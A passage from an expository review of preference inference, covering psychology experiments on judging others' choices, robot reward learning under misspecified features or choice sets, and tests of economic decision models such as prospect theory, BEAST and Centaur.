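People evidently allow for a change of mind, and an observer who couldn't would have to attribute every detour to clumsiness. But the model in the bottom row involves almost no reasoning about plans, and it does nearly as well as the best model. The two differ mainly when the dot's latest steps fit A and B equally. In those cases, people still used the earlier part of the path, and rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the dot had gone around a gap that led to B. Most paths in the experiments didn't require people to use the earlier part.

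### What a costly choice reveals

In 2016, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum named the general idea behind these models the naive utility calculus. People expect one another to choose whatever gives the greatest utility, which is the reward minus the cost of getting it. A choice is therefore better evidence of a preference when it costs more.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a stranger strongly prefers coffee, strongly prefers tea or doesn't care. Let coffee be worth 3 more than tea in the first case, 3 less in the second and the same in the third. With β = 1, the probability that the stranger buys coffee is

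σ(extra value of coffee − extra cost of coffee)

If the coffee and tea stalls are side by side, the cost is the same. If tea is at hand and coffee requires a walk that costs 3, the probabilities are much lower:

| The stranger | Buys coffee, stalls side by side | Buys coffee, after a walk |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers coffee | 95% | 50% |
| Doesn't care | 50% | 4.7% |
| Strongly prefers tea | 4.7% | 0.2% |

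Since the three cases start out equally likely, the observer divides each figure by its column total. The chance that a stranger strongly prefers coffee is 64% if they buy it when the stalls are next to each other, and 91% if they walk for it. The observer learns much less if the stranger buys tea when coffee requires a walk, which only lowers the chance from 33% to 20%.

These inferences depend on the observer correctly judging the effort involved and the options available. If the stranger was walking that way anyway, the purchase took no extra effort and 64% is the correct answer. If the tea stall was closed, the purchase doesn't show whether the stranger prefers coffee to tea, and the chance should have stayed at 33%.

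### Adults judging other people's choices

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave this kind of model a harder test in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. Eighty-five students took part. Some ranked 47 written choices between bags of sweets, with each bag's contents listed, by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked sweet X. The others ranked the same choices with electric shocks in place of sweets, by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

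The model uses the Boltzmann formula and adds up the values of a bag's contents. In a simplified version, each sweet is worth 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a 40% chance of 2. If someone takes X when the alternative is A, the chance that X is worth 2 to them rises to 51%. If the alternatives are A and B, it rises to 56%. In both the model and the students' judgments, the strongest evidence came from someone who took a single X and left a bag of four different sweets.

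For sweets, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, without any adjustment to fit their answers. For shocks, the correlation was 0.90. Jern and colleagues also tried a version that considers only how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best, and ignores how likely it would be otherwise. For sweets, that version's ranking correlated negatively with the students' ranking (−0.51).

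An older approach in social psychology holds that people use rules of thumb, such as counting how many options the person turned down. Jern and colleagues gave a statistical model ten such features and let it learn how much weight to give each. On choices it had not been trained on, it averaged 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks. A version designed to avoid overfitting reached 0.85 for sweets and 0.88 for shocks, and the shock result was almost as good as that of the model of choice. A rule based on a single feature also predicted 21 of the 39 remaining students in the shock group better than the model of choice did. People may therefore often take shortcuts when judging unpleasant options, and averages over many students can hide this.

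The results provide little evidence about which behavioural model people have in mind. Replacing the Boltzmann formula with two other standard rules for how value affects choice gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 for sweets. A further experiment did rule out one model, because people didn't expect others always to choose the best option. A designer who wanted to copy human assumptions into a machine would learn that people treat choices as noisy, but not what kind of noise they assume.

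### Are the inferences right?

*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites several of these experiments as evidence that people are "adept at inferring preferences from behaviour". The experiments show that people draw similar conclusions and that a model can reproduce them. They don't test whether those conclusions are correct, because the squirrel puppet, the dot representing an alien and the hypothetical people choosing sweets had no real preferences.

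Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, invented 32 films that varied in genre, setting and mood. Participants watched someone choose between pairs of films, then predicted that person's choices between pairs from a different set. When the "person" was a program with perfectly consistent tastes, and each film was labelled with keywords for its features, participants were right 77% of the time. With a real person and no keywords, they were right 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

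That is only slightly better than chance. Some of the shortfall arises because the people's choices were hard to predict. A choice model with the same evidence and full knowledge of each film's features was only 59% accurate. Even when it learned from half of a person's choices and predicted the other half, and then the reverse, its accuracy averaged 61%. Either people's tastes in invented films are inconsistent or they depend on things other than genre, setting and mood, such as the poster.

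Some participants seemed to predict what they would have chosen themselves. Vélez and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to their own tastes and how much to the other person's choices. The most common estimate was no weight on their own tastes, but a smaller group relied only on their own tastes, and others mixed the two. When two people have similar tastes, though, this method can't distinguish projecting one's own tastes from learning the other person's.

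Projection is a sensible soft bias when an observer knows almost nothing about someone, because people often like the same things. It becomes an error when the observer keeps relying on it whatever the evidence. Someone who has watched a stranger choose dozens of films and still predicts only from their own tastes is using projection as a hard restriction, as the 14-month-olds seemed to do with the crackers.

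People also mistake circumstances for desires. In a 1967 experiment, Jones and Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they tended to think that the writers believed what they had written. Jern's students avoided the equivalent mistake by ranking choices with only one option last. But each card showed them exactly what was available and gave them nothing else to consider, whereas in ordinary life we often see what a person chose without seeing what other options they had.

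Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman note that an observer who assumes nearly optimal choices can also misread people who have false beliefs, plan badly or discount the future inconsistently. To such an observer, someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed appears to want a walk. Adults can make some allowance for the failings they know about in others.

### Beyond snacks and toys

These experiments don't settle whether the assumptions are innate. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, fail Woodward's test, and infants begin to pass it between three and five months. This suggests that they learn about goals from their own reaching. But Woo's experiments indicate that infants can infer the goals of reaches they can't yet make, so practice at reaching doesn't seem to be essential. They could still have learned from watching others. The evidence on efficient movement comes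 from infants of six to twelve months, and even the youngest could have learned from seeing people walk around furniture. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review many reports of psychological reasoning in the first two years and rival interpretations of them.

The models can't settle this either, because they assume a rule for how preferences produce choices and don't explain where a child gets it. There is a stronger case that children learn that tastes differ. Lucas and colleagues predict that children who see more disagreement should understand this earlier, and they report some support for the prediction.

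It is also unclear how far the assumptions extend. The experiments use toys, snacks, sweets, shocks, mazes and films, where there are few options, the drawbacks are obvious and choosing takes seconds. People choose a career or a religion only once or twice, from options that nobody else can list and with drawbacks that others can only guess. With moral choices, the observer also has to distinguish what someone wants from what they think they ought to do, even though both can lead to the same act.

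Even the film study treated the person's next choice as their true preference. This is a fair test for films, where choosing one is nearly the same as wanting to watch it, but it would not be fair for a smoker who is trying to quit.

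## Experiments in which the learner's options leave out the true preference

Researchers can't directly check what a smoker who keeps trying to quit really wants. In an experiment, though, they can tell participants what to want, or simulate a person with a known reward function, and then measure exactly how far the learner's answer is from the truth. Several groups have used this method to measure the error caused by wrong assumptions, such as leaving a feature out of the learner's hypothesis space or giving the learner a false model of the person's options or way of planning. Most of these experiments use robot arms or small simulated worlds, and the researchers decided what to leave out.

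### A push that the robot misreads

In 2018, robots that learned from physical corrections commonly scored a path by a weighted sum of features their designers had picked. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe what happens when the designers leave out a feature that matters to the person. A robot arm carrying a cup passes too close to a person, who pushes it away. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, and the push happens to lower the arm a little. The robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table and keeps it low for the rest of the task.

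The ordinary learning rule produces this mistake:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected path − features of the old path)

The weights apply to costs, so the robot looks for paths with a low weighted sum, and α sets the size of each update. The push reduced the distance from the table, so the weight on that distance goes up. A Bayesian learner that tracks its uncertainty has the same problem, because it compares its hypotheses only with each other, and their probabilities add up to one even if all of them are wrong.

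Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses could explain the push, by treating β in the Boltzmann formula as something to learn. The robot first works out how the push changed its features. It then calculates the gentlest push that would have made the same change. Someone who only wants the arm lower has no reason to shove it sideways, so a push that took much more effort than necessary was probably about something else. The estimate is

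β̂ = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push))

where effort is the squared size of the push and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push.

Suppose there are two dimensions, and only the downward part of a push changes the distance from the table. A push of 1 unit down and 0.3 sideways has an effort of 1.09, while the gentlest push that lowers the arm by the same amount has an effort of 1, so β̂ is about 11. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways has an effort of 10, so β̂ is about 0.11. The ordinary rule would produce the same update from both pushes because they lower the arm equally.

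Finally, the robot uses β̂ and the change in features to calculate the probability that the push concerned a feature it has, and multiplies the update to its weights by that probability. If the probability is zero, the weights don't change.

The robot needs expected values of β̂ for each kind of push. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one particular thing, such as the arm's distance from the table or the tilt of the cup. They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had had different sets of features, and found it was significantly higher when the set included the feature being corrected. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have learned something false from them.

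In the main study, 12 participants corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's set of features included the relevant one in one task and left it out in another. Participants tried both learning rules in random order, without knowing how either worked. Beforehand, the researchers showed them the path to teach, so everyone had the same known preference.

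The cautious rule brought the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one when the robot lacked the feature, and the two rules did about equally well when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious rule, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot with no feature for tilt can't learn to hold a cup upright, and the cautious rule only stops it from learning something else instead. The test conditions were also favourable, because participants knew exactly what to correct and ten of the 12 had technical backgrounds.

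### When the fit is misleading

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to full demonstrations. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Its hypotheses paired 19 combinations of feature weights with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. All 171 pairs had the same prior probability, and the robot updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Twelve people then guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to the table.

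| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Nothing in particular, with very low confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop, with high confidence |
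| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot had an explanation that fit these paths well but was wrong. Other people ignored the laptop when choosing their paths, which lowered the robot's confidence when it considered all the demonstrations together.

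The fourth case shows the opposite mistake. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path by this measure drops to the table immediately and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is smoother and more natural, but the robot treated this as noise. Its model fit these demonstrations poorly even though no feature was missing. A robot that discarded every demonstration that its model fit poorly could therefore throw away good evidence.

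Low confidence can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy or that the behavioural model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong hypothesis space from a wrong behavioural model. The method can also attribute the effect of a missing feature to slight noise. This becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because a large space almost always contains some hypothesis that fits a single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations to rule out every wrong hypothesis. Enlarging the space can make it less likely that the true preference is missing, but harder to detect when it is.

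### Whether to obey

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a person's push could stop and ask, or ignore the push and carry on with the task. Ignoring it can be a bad choice because when the person lets go, the arm returns to its old path, close to their body.

In *Should robots be obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues asked the more general question of whether a robot should follow orders. People make mistakes, so a robot that knew someone's preferences well could sometimes serve them better by overruling an order. The case for overruling is weaker when the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about, because an order that looks like a mistake may be a response to that feature.

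A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that, judged by the robot's features, an order is worth 2 less than the robot's own plan. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who cares only about those features would give that order 12% of the time. If the robot assumes that its features are complete, it will be certain that the order is a mistake. Now suppose it allows a 10% chance that the person cares about something else and would definitely give this order because of it. The chance that the order is right becomes

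0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.12) ≈ 48%

The robot should then obey if overruling a correct order would leave the person worse off by slightly more than 2. If the person repeats the order, and any mistakes are independent, the chance rises to 89%. So a robot whose features may be incomplete has good reason to defer to a person who insists, particularly when it doesn't know how much is at stake. But if the same mistaken belief caused both orders, the second adds much less evidence.

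### Alternatives the person never considered

A robot can have all the features it needs and still misread a choice if it is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. If a robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

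Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by whether the best option was available to the person and by how the robot's assumed options differed from the real ones. They simulated each class in four small grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best path from their own options, and the robot inferred how much they minded lava and spending time in the grid. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

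| Was the best option available to the person? | The robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The first two rows are symmetric, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping the real list and the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. The average regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely, though an individual error can still do harm.

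The last class is the worst because it can lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person has only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list of options leaves out the other bad path and includes several shorter, safer ones, the person appears to have chosen the worst path on the list. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long paths. The exact average regret for this class means little, because one of the 24 runs accounts for about half of it.

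Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of options, so that the robot is less likely to leave out something the person considered. But extra options can also mislead the robot. In the peanut example, it went wrong because it included a pack that the shopper hadn't noticed. If it had assumed that only the expensive pack was available, it would have learned nothing from the purchase and done no harm. Adding options can therefore move an error from the upper rows of the table to the lower ones.

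The lists in these runs were random, which Freedman and colleagues concede is unrealistic. In another grid, they simulated a person who made a small and natural mistake about the word "goal" and so considered only paths that ended at the goal, even though another path avoided the lava entirely. Regret was 0.67, higher than the average in any class except the worst.

### Learning a person's biases

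Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner that treats mistakes as random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. A designer could build in people's tendency to underestimate how long things take, but would also need to know every other relevant bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data, using a neural network as the planner.

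Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that a learner can't infer both how a person plans and what their rewards are from behaviour without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two. One version of the learner was given the person's reward function for some tasks. The other assumed that people plan nearly optimally, so it first trained its network model of the person's planning on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted that model and the rewards together.

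They simulated six kinds of demonstrator on small grids. One planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were inconsistent over time in different ways. Each also had a version that made random mistakes. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward function, averaged over the six kinds.

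| The learner's planner | No random mistakes | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then learns | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners avoided the large failures that came from a wrong fixed assumption. But when demonstrators made no random mistakes, the network's planning errors hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need a middle ground between learning biases and assuming them. The table supports learning more strongly for people who make random mistakes, as everyone does. Networks better than those of 2019 may also reduce the loss from planning errors.

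The grids make this test easy in one respect, because a robot can score well by finding the most valuable square and staying there, without learning the value of everything else.

A learner that started without the assumption of near-optimal planning earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started with that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for a learner that predicts actions well but earns little reward.

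### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that a nearly correct behavioural model may not lead to a nearly correct reward function. When actions can vary continuously, as with a joystick, they can construct, for any dataset, a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the learner's model but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. The construction is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, as if someone favoured one joystick position but not the positions right next to it.

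For more natural behaviour, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

The divergence measures how much the person's action probabilities differ from the model's, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward's parameters move away from their best values. The result requires behaviour to respond sensibly to rewards. For example, making chocolate more valuable to someone who already prefers it to vanilla must not make them choose vanilla.

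This result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found that even a tiny error in the discount factor removes any useful guarantee. But Hong and colleagues, unlike Skalse and Abate, assume that the data determine a single reward function. This assumption excludes the huge bonuses and penalties that cancelled out in the kitchen example.

They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. People misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming skilled play was a poor way to infer where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players and gradually mixed its behaviour into the learner's model of them. As the model improved, the learner's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate.

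This is encouraging, but the learner had to find only one number, and the researchers improved the model by moving it directly towards the players' actual behaviour. A designer who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that this brings the model as a whole closer to the truth.

If the learner has the right model, a person's bias can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan and colleagues, gives an example with two rewards beside a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so their path doesn't show which one they prefer, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

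### Adding the missing feature

The cautious robot avoids learning the wrong lesson from a push, but the person has to push it again next time. Bobu and Tomlin (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the person teach the missing feature instead. When the robot can't explain a correction, it asks the person to guide it from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, someone could teach distance from their body by moving the arm from right beside them to far away. The robot learns to calculate the feature from its raw state, such as its position, and then adds it to the reward function with its own weight.

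Such a movement is informative because the robot can assume that the feature falls steadily along it, so twenty points on the path give the order of 190 pairs. In tests with a real arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data and generalised better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations and raw states. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. In that version, the person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the task, so they have to know in advance which features matter.

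Language is often an easier way to tell a robot what matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to decide which parts of the robot's state are relevant to an instruction. A single sentence could resolve the confusion between the laptop and the person's body by naming the right one. In the paper's simulations, people cared about up to five features, including the cup's orientation and its distance from the person's face. Simply giving the instruction to the reward network wasn't enough, because the network could still rely on accidental correlations in the demonstrations.

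One version of *Masked IRL* imposes a hard restriction by setting to zero the inputs that the language model labels irrelevant. Another version uses the language model's selection only in the training loss. In both, the language model selects from inputs that the robot already has.

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people can also change the robot's features by correcting them in words, over several rounds if necessary, while demonstrations determine each feature's weight. This division makes sense because someone can easily say "keep away from my face" but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay that is worth. It also moves part of the problem from the designer to whatever translates the words into features. If a language model does this and gets the person's meaning wrong, the robot can gain a new feature and still lack the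 right one.

The robot can also ask the person for more information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have it compare a person's demonstrations. If a feature stays much the same across them, the person was probably controlling it, while a feature that varies widely may have been left unclear. The robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered the intended reward better than random questions or passive observation.

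However, the robot can ask only about features it already has. If someone is steering the arm away from their body, but the robot has features only for the table and the laptop, it may ask how much they care about the laptop. The person then has to realise that the robot is asking about the wrong feature.

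## Restricted and flexible models tested on human choices

In the robot experiments, the researchers knew what people wanted because they had assigned the task or simulated the people. Nobody knows this about ordinary choices, but researchers can fit a model to some of the choices and check how well it predicts the rest. Economists and psychologists have done this with large sets of gambles and moral dilemmas, comparing theories with a few adjustable parameters to neural networks with thousands. The results give some idea of how much predictive accuracy a restriction loses, and how much data a learner needs before it can do without one.

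### Completeness

Different people answer the same question differently, so even the best possible model makes errors. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure that allows for this:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error)

A model scores 0 if it predicts no better than the naive rule, and 1 if it predicts as well as possible from the same information. When many people have answered each question, the error of a lookup table that predicts each question's average answer is a good estimate of the lowest achievable error. Like the café learner that admits every pattern of likes and dislikes, the table can't predict answers to new questions, but it is used here only to estimate that error.

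Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people judge risks. In the experiment they used, people saw 25 lotteries with two possible prizes each and named the sure sum that they considered as good as each lottery. The theory values a lottery at

w(p)·v(larger prize) + (1 − w(p))·v(smaller prize)

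where v(z) = zᵅ, w(p) = ηpᵞ / (ηpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ), and p is the probability of the larger prize. The number α bends the value of money, while γ and η bend the probabilities. If all three equal 1, the formula gives the lottery's expected value, which is the naive rule here.

The average squared error was 98.32 for expected value, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the lookup table, so

completeness = (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) ≈ 0.95

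With three adjustable parameters, prospect theory achieves 95% of the possible improvement on expected value, but this does not mean it predicts 95% of the variation in people's answers. Even the lookup table has almost two-thirds of the naive rule's error, because people disagree. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) gives an example from the same lotteries. A 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs is worth 19 francs on average, but the 179 participants valued it at anything from 1 to 20 francs, with a mean of 15.16. That mean is the best single prediction for the group, but a poor one for many of its members.

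Liang lists other settings where economic theories come close to the best achievable prediction, including choices between lotteries with three outcomes and rates of cooperation in a repeated game. She adds that flexible algorithms might still do better with more data.

### Restrictiveness

A theory can score well because it matches people or because it could match almost anything. The VC dimension would help to distinguish these cases, but it is hard to calculate for most economic theories. Fudenberg and colleagues use simulation instead. They invent random sets of answers that obey a few minimal rules: the sure sum must lie between the two prizes, and a clearly better lottery can't get a lower value. They then fit the theory to each invented dataset:

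restrictiveness = average of (error of the theory's best fit / error of the naive rule)

Here the errors are squared distances from the invented answers. A theory that can fit every dataset scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1.

Over 100 invented datasets, prospect theory scored 0.29. It therefore removes 71% of the naive rule's error on random answers, compared with 95% on real ones. So the theory does capture something about people, but much of its success comes from flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested versions that fix some of the numbers at 1:

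| Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| γ and η (bent probabilities only) | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| α (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Fixing α reduces accuracy very little and rules out many more patterns. Fixing γ and η excludes most of what people do. The second and third rows have the same number of parameters, but the version that bends only probabilities is more accurate and more restrictive.

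Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, shows that parameter counts can badly mislead. He compared expected utility with a theory that distorts only probabilities, each with two adjustable parameters, and simulated 10,000 datasets from each. When expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that penalise models for their number of parameters identified it only 48% of the time. Its parameters both affect how sharply the value of money levels off, while the rival's control different features of its curve, so the rival could often fit the noise in the data better than the true theory did. Testing on held-back choices, the method most of this research relies on, was right only 68% of the time, and a criterion that measured flexibility directly was right 99% of the time.

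### Plausible parameter values

Prospect theory's formula also allows for behavior that economists don't expect, such as treating a 5% chance and a 95% chance as almost the same. Einsiedler therefore defines a theory as a formula together with a probability distribution over its parameters. She takes the distribution from published estimates, draws parameter values from it at random and scores the resulting predictions on new people without any fitting. The distribution adds a soft bias to the hard restriction imposed by the formula.

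Her naive rule predicts the midpoint between the two prizes, so her figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Disappointment aversion, the third theory in the table, usually gives the better prize less weight than its probability.

| Theory | Completeness when fitted to the data | With published parameter values | With all permitted values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | −0.50 |
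| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | −0.83 |

A negative score means that a random draw does worse than guessing the midpoint, so prospect theory's formula predicts badly without knowledge of plausible values. With published values, it retains two-thirds of its fitted completeness before it is fitted to any answers from the new group. On Einsiedler's version of restrictiveness, the formula alone scores 0.14, and adding the published distribution raises the score to 0.96. The soft bias therefore accounts for almost all of what the theory rules out in practice.

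The right-hand column understates how well the formula would do for many learners, because Einsiedler scores each random draw separately and then averages the errors. A learner that averaged the predictions first would have a completeness of 0.81 for prospect theory, even if it treated all permitted values as equally likely. The published values also include estimates from this same experiment, although its paper is only one of 166 in the analysis that Einsiedler used.

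### Training a network on a theory first

If most of a theory's value lies in its soft bias, a designer could give that bias to a flexible model. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this with a psychological model called BEAST. In BEAST, a person chooses gamble A over gamble B if

(A's advantage in estimated expected value) + (A's advantage in mental samples) + noise > 0

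The mental samples reflect four tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and avoiding immediate regret.

BEAST was the baseline in a 2015 competition to predict how often people would choose each of two gambles, with only 90 problems. Standard machine-learning methods given just the description of each gamble did much worse than BEAST, and the winner was a slightly modified BEAST with no machine learning. No version of prospect theory reached the top ten. This doesn't contradict the theory's 95% completeness on the 25 lotteries, because completeness applies only to the questions it was measured on. The competition had more complicated gambles, sometimes hid the probabilities and let people see the results of earlier choices.

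Bourgin and colleagues trained their network in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 artificial problems and calculated BEAST's prediction for each.
2. They trained a network to reproduce those predictions.
3. They continued training it on the small set of human choices, with very small adjustments so that it kept most of what it had learned.

The network starts out close to BEAST, but training on human data can move it away wherever BEAST is wrong. It beat all earlier entries on the 2015 problems and on a larger set from 2018. Bourgin and colleagues then collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems. Even with this much data, starting from BEAST reduced the network's error and made training more efficient. Theory can therefore still help a learner that has thousands of problems to learn from.

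Neural networks can also help to test theories. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) built theories as neural networks and tested them on about ten thousand gambles. Such a network can learn the shape of a curve such as v or w from the data, while the theory determines how the curves combine. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out that this approach shows how well various theories fit people's choices but doesn't provide a way to learn how one individual decides.

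### Where the network overtakes the theory

Moral dilemmas provide an even larger test. The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing one of two groups, and it collected about 40 million decisions. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million in which both groups were pedestrians. Their restricted model scores each group by

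value = Σ (weight of each kind of character × number in the group) + penalties

It then applies the Boltzmann formula to the two values. The model has 22 numbers to learn. Twenty are the values of different kinds of character, including girls, doctors and dogs. The other two are penalties, one applied if saving the group requires the car to swerve and one if the group is crossing illegally. A neural network with more than 3,000 learned numbers received the same description of each dilemma, but its structure didn't require the characters' values to add up, or a girl to count the same on the left as on the right.

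The restricted model did very well on small samples, while the network did badly. As the samples grew, the restricted model hardly improved, but the network kept improving and eventually overtook it.

A standard approximation shows what determines the crossover. On new choices, a model with k fitted numbers and n observations has an average loss about k/2n above that of the best hypothesis in its space. If the network's best hypothesis has a loss lower by Δ than the restricted model's, the network moves ahead at roughly

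n = (3,000 − 22) / 2Δ

On the scale where guessing by coin toss has a loss of 0.69, an advantage of 0.01 would require about 150,000 choices, and an advantage of 0.001 about 1.5 million. The approximation is crude for neural networks, whose soft biases often let them learn from fewer choices. Still, it suggests that a system serving one person won't get near the crossover, because nobody will answer 150,000 questions about their preferences. Such a system can use a small model of that person, or a large model of many people that it adjusts to that person, much as Bourgin and colleagues adjusted their network to human data.

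Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to find out what the restricted model was missing. The largest gaps between the restricted model and the data are a poor guide, because among millions of dilemmas they are mostly noise. In the most extreme case, more than 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. The restricted model and the network both predicted the opposite. Chance alone could hardly produce such a result if most people would save the humans, so the data may have been faulty.

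They therefore compared the restricted model with the network's predictions instead of the raw data, which is the better comparison once the network's errors are smaller than the noise. The comparison led them to add features for differences between the two groups, such as age and sex, and these closed much of the gap. They also found three subtler patterns in how people judge criminals and assign responsibility, and confirmed them in new experiments. Much of the restricted model's error had come from missing features, which a designer can add while keeping the model small and readable.

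### Prediction without a mechanism

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much more flexible model, Centaur, which is a language model trained on people's choices in psychological experiments. Centaur receives each experiment as text, with the instructions and the choices so far, and produces the next choice.

One of its tests is the two-step task. A person picks one of two options, each of which usually leads to a particular second stage and occasionally to the other one. There they choose again and may win a reward. If they win after an unusual transition, someone who plans ahead will switch options, because the other one is more likely to lead back to the reward, while someone who repeats whatever worked will pick the same option again. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's average loss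 in predicting people's choices on this task is 0.51, equivalent to assigning a probability of about 60% to the choice a person made. When Centaur does the task itself, its runs divide between planning, repeating and mixtures of the two in much the same way as people do.

The paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning, so behaving like people doesn't show that it reaches its choices as they do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. In Fudenberg and colleagues' terms, the objection is that Centaur has very low restrictiveness. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also rejects the claim that Centaur is general across domains.

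These criticisms matter little if the goal is only to predict the next choice in a familiar kind of experiment, but they matter more for preference learning. Prospect theory has separate curves for the value of money and the treatment of probabilities, so a designer can ask which of them reflects what a person wants. A designer can't do this with Centaur because it has no such separate parts.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

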